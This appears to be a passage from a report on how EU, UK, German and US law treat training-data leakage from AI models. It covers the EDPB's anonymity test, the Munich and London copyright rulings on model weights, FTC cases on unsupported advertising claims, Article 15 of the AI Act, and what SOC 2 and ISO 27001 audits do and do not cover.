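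The EU rule comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had stolen data. The court held that the agency had to prove its security was adequate, but that the theft alone didn't prove otherwise.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, which gives suppliers a reason to call their models anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out a test for such claims. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

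- Someone extracts the person's data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains the data by questioning the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

Regulators should consider every method that the supplier or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Because the test protects each person, a low average isn't enough. If staff could extract passages from 800 of the hospital's 100,000 letters, the model would probably fail, even though that is less than 1% of them. An output filter helps only with the second condition, since someone who has the weights can bypass it. A model designed to answer questions about people in its training data can't be anonymous.

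Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. The EDPB also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Ideally, the developer's records should include:

- an assessment of the risks to people's privacy, or the reasons for not making one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer
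- the measures taken at each stage to make people harder to identify, with the threat model behind them and the sources of the training data
- evidence that the model should resist attacks in theory, including the ratio of training data to parameters
- reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results
- whatever the developer told customers about the remaining risks

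If these records don't allow a regulator to confirm that the protection works, the regulator can find that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule without having to show that the model leaked anything. If a hospital uses another company's model and that model contains personal data, regulators will also consider whether the hospital properly checked that the developer had obtained and used the data lawfully.

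The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, gives more detail on how to judge an attack. One of its methods, like differential privacy, compares a version of the data or model that includes Jane Smith's records with one that doesn't. If an attacker can infer her diagnosis only from the version with her records, that version contains information about her. If the attacker can infer it from both, the inference comes from facts about people in general, as in the warfarin attack.

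An attack on a single person can be enough to show that a dataset isn't anonymous, but the attacker must have good reason to believe the result. For example, the EDPB doesn't count it as identification when someone estimates every employee's salary and gets one right but can't tell which one. Testers apply similar reasoning when they measure membership inference at a very low false-positive rate.

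The draft also says companies shouldn't call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

### Hamburg's opposing view

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had reached a different conclusion in July 2024. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argues that language models store no personal data, so the GDPR doesn't cover merely keeping one on a server.

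The HmbBfDI first argues that a model doesn't contain the name "Mia Müller", only tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and the statistical links between them. In its view, these links reflect patterns in language and contain no information about a particular person. The EDPB disagrees, saying that a model can absorb personal data into its parameters and that this still counts as personal data if someone can extract it.

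The EDPB's argument is more convincing. A letter saved on a disk is also broken into pieces that mean nothing individually, but it is still a letter because a computer can reassemble them. Recovering one patient's letter is enough for a breach, even though, as the HmbBfDI points out, no key restores all of a model's training data the way a key restores an encrypted file.

EU law excludes methods of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the HmbBfDI's second argument is that extraction attacks may be both. They require expertise, and the attacker needs the training data to check whether an output is real or invented. This argument is reasonable for a stranger questioning a public chatbot, but weaker for a nurse who already knows the start of a neighbour's letter and can recognise the rest.

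Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, regulators can generally assume that people obey the law, but not if there is good evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. The draft adds that most known attacks are becoming cheaper and easier, and that AI agents will probably speed this up.

Even on the view of Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), a supplier can't simply say that its model won't leak data. The authority still applies the GDPR to training and to a chatbot's answers, and it tells organisations that run models to take their own measures against data extraction.

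### Two copyright rulings on model weights

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled differently on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI under German copyright law over the lyrics of nine German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost exactly when asked simple questions, such as what the chorus of a named song was. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. The court found the outputs too long and complex to be a coincidence. It held that the weights contained copies of the lyrics, and that GEMA didn't have to show where in the model they were.

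The court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. OpenAI has appealed, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve.

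The same Munich chamber ruled against Suno, a music generator, on 31 July 2026. According to a summary DATEV published, GEMA's prompts contained a song's lyrics, title and style but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. This was a sensible precaution, because the prompts could not have supplied the music the court was asked to compare. The judgment was not yet final when the court announced it.

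In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because the evidence indicated that Stability had trained the model outside the UK. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced, after Stability agreed to block the prompts at issue, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. This left a claim of secondary infringement, which under UK law means dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. Getty therefore had to show that the model was an "infringing copy". The judge held that it wasn't, because the model's weights ["do not store" any of the photographs](#).

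 IRIS Merlin (2026), a legal bulletin, quotes the judge's description of the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learnt in training.

Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it has never contained a copy. In December 2025, a High Court judge let Getty appeal on that point (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

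In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about 100 training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, after trying 350,000 of the most frequently repeated ones, so the London ruling shouldn't be taken as proof that nobody can extract an image from the model. The Munich ruling covers a handful of famous songs that probably appeared many times in the training data, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would reproduce a hospital letter that appeared only once.

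Neither case is a ruling on data security. Copyright protects how something is expressed, not the facts, so a chatbot that reveals in its own words that a patient has HIV may not infringe copyright. Reproducing the lyrics of a hit song can infringe copyright but reveals nothing secret. Neither court had to decide what an attacker could do, how many attempts it would take or whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

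The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the question soon. It is considering its first case on generative AI, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google. The court's adviser recommended in November that it leave the questions about training unanswered, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The court doesn't have to follow this advice.

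### Evidence before advertising

Under its 1984 Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a factual advertising claim as deceptive if the company made it without a reasonable basis. A supplier that advertises a model as leak-proof before testing it therefore breaks this rule even if a later test supports the claim, though the FTC may consider the result when deciding whether to act.

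The amount of evidence a company needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts would consider reasonable. A company that mentions a particular kind of proof, such as "independent tests", must have it. Few experts would accept a standard set of fixed attacks as sufficient evidence that a model never reveals patient data.

In November 2024, the FTC took action against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to places such as schools and hospitals. It alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. At one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. When the school made the system more sensitive, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims about its scanners, and some schools could cancel their contracts.

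Evolv's scanners protect buildings, but a supplier of AI intrusion detectors could mislead customers in the same way, by advertising how many attacks its product catches without mentioning the false alarms.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado is more relevant to leakage tests. Workado advertised that its tool could tell with 98% accuracy whether AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that the tool's model was trained only on academic writing, and that in independent tests on general text it was 53% accurate. The final order requires Workado to have and keep competent and reliable evidence for claims about the tool's effectiveness. A supplier would make a similar mistake if it measured leakage on Wikipedia articles and advertised the result to hospitals.

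### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, deals with attacks on models more directly. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to "confidentiality attacks". The Act doesn't define this term, but its introductory text gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model.

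Providers must also keep technical documentation that describes their cybersecurity measures and includes signed and dated test reports. But Article 15 sets no maximum leakage rate and doesn't specify which attacks to test against, so two providers could test very differently and both claim to comply.

The Article covers AI systems for uses listed in the Act, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. A chatbot that only finds and summarises records may fall outside both groups, while one that suggests diagnoses could count as a medical device.

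The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a hospital in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and its contract with the supplier.

### What security certificates cover

Suppliers often answer questions about leakage with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Both concern the way an organisation manages security.

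A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of a company's controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Every report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include confidentiality and privacy.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, a company has to identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them and show an auditor that it follows its own system. The company also decides which parts of its business to include, so a certificate might cover its data centre but not the team that trains its models.

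Either audit could cover leakage. If a supplier lists extraction as a risk and promises to test every model for it, an auditor may check that the tests took place. But neither standard limits how much a model may leak, and an ISO certificate doesn't include test results. A supplier could test with a weak attack and still keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own procedure.

These documents therefore meet only part of what regulators want. Under the EDPB's test, a SOC 2 report could help show that few employees can reach the training data or copy the weights, but the developer would still need results from attacks on the model. In the United States, the report could support an advertising claim that an auditor had examined the company's controls, but not a claim that the model doesn't reveal its training data.

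When a supplier offers a certificate, the hospital should check that it covers the service it is buying, then ask for the leakage test on the exact model version it will use.
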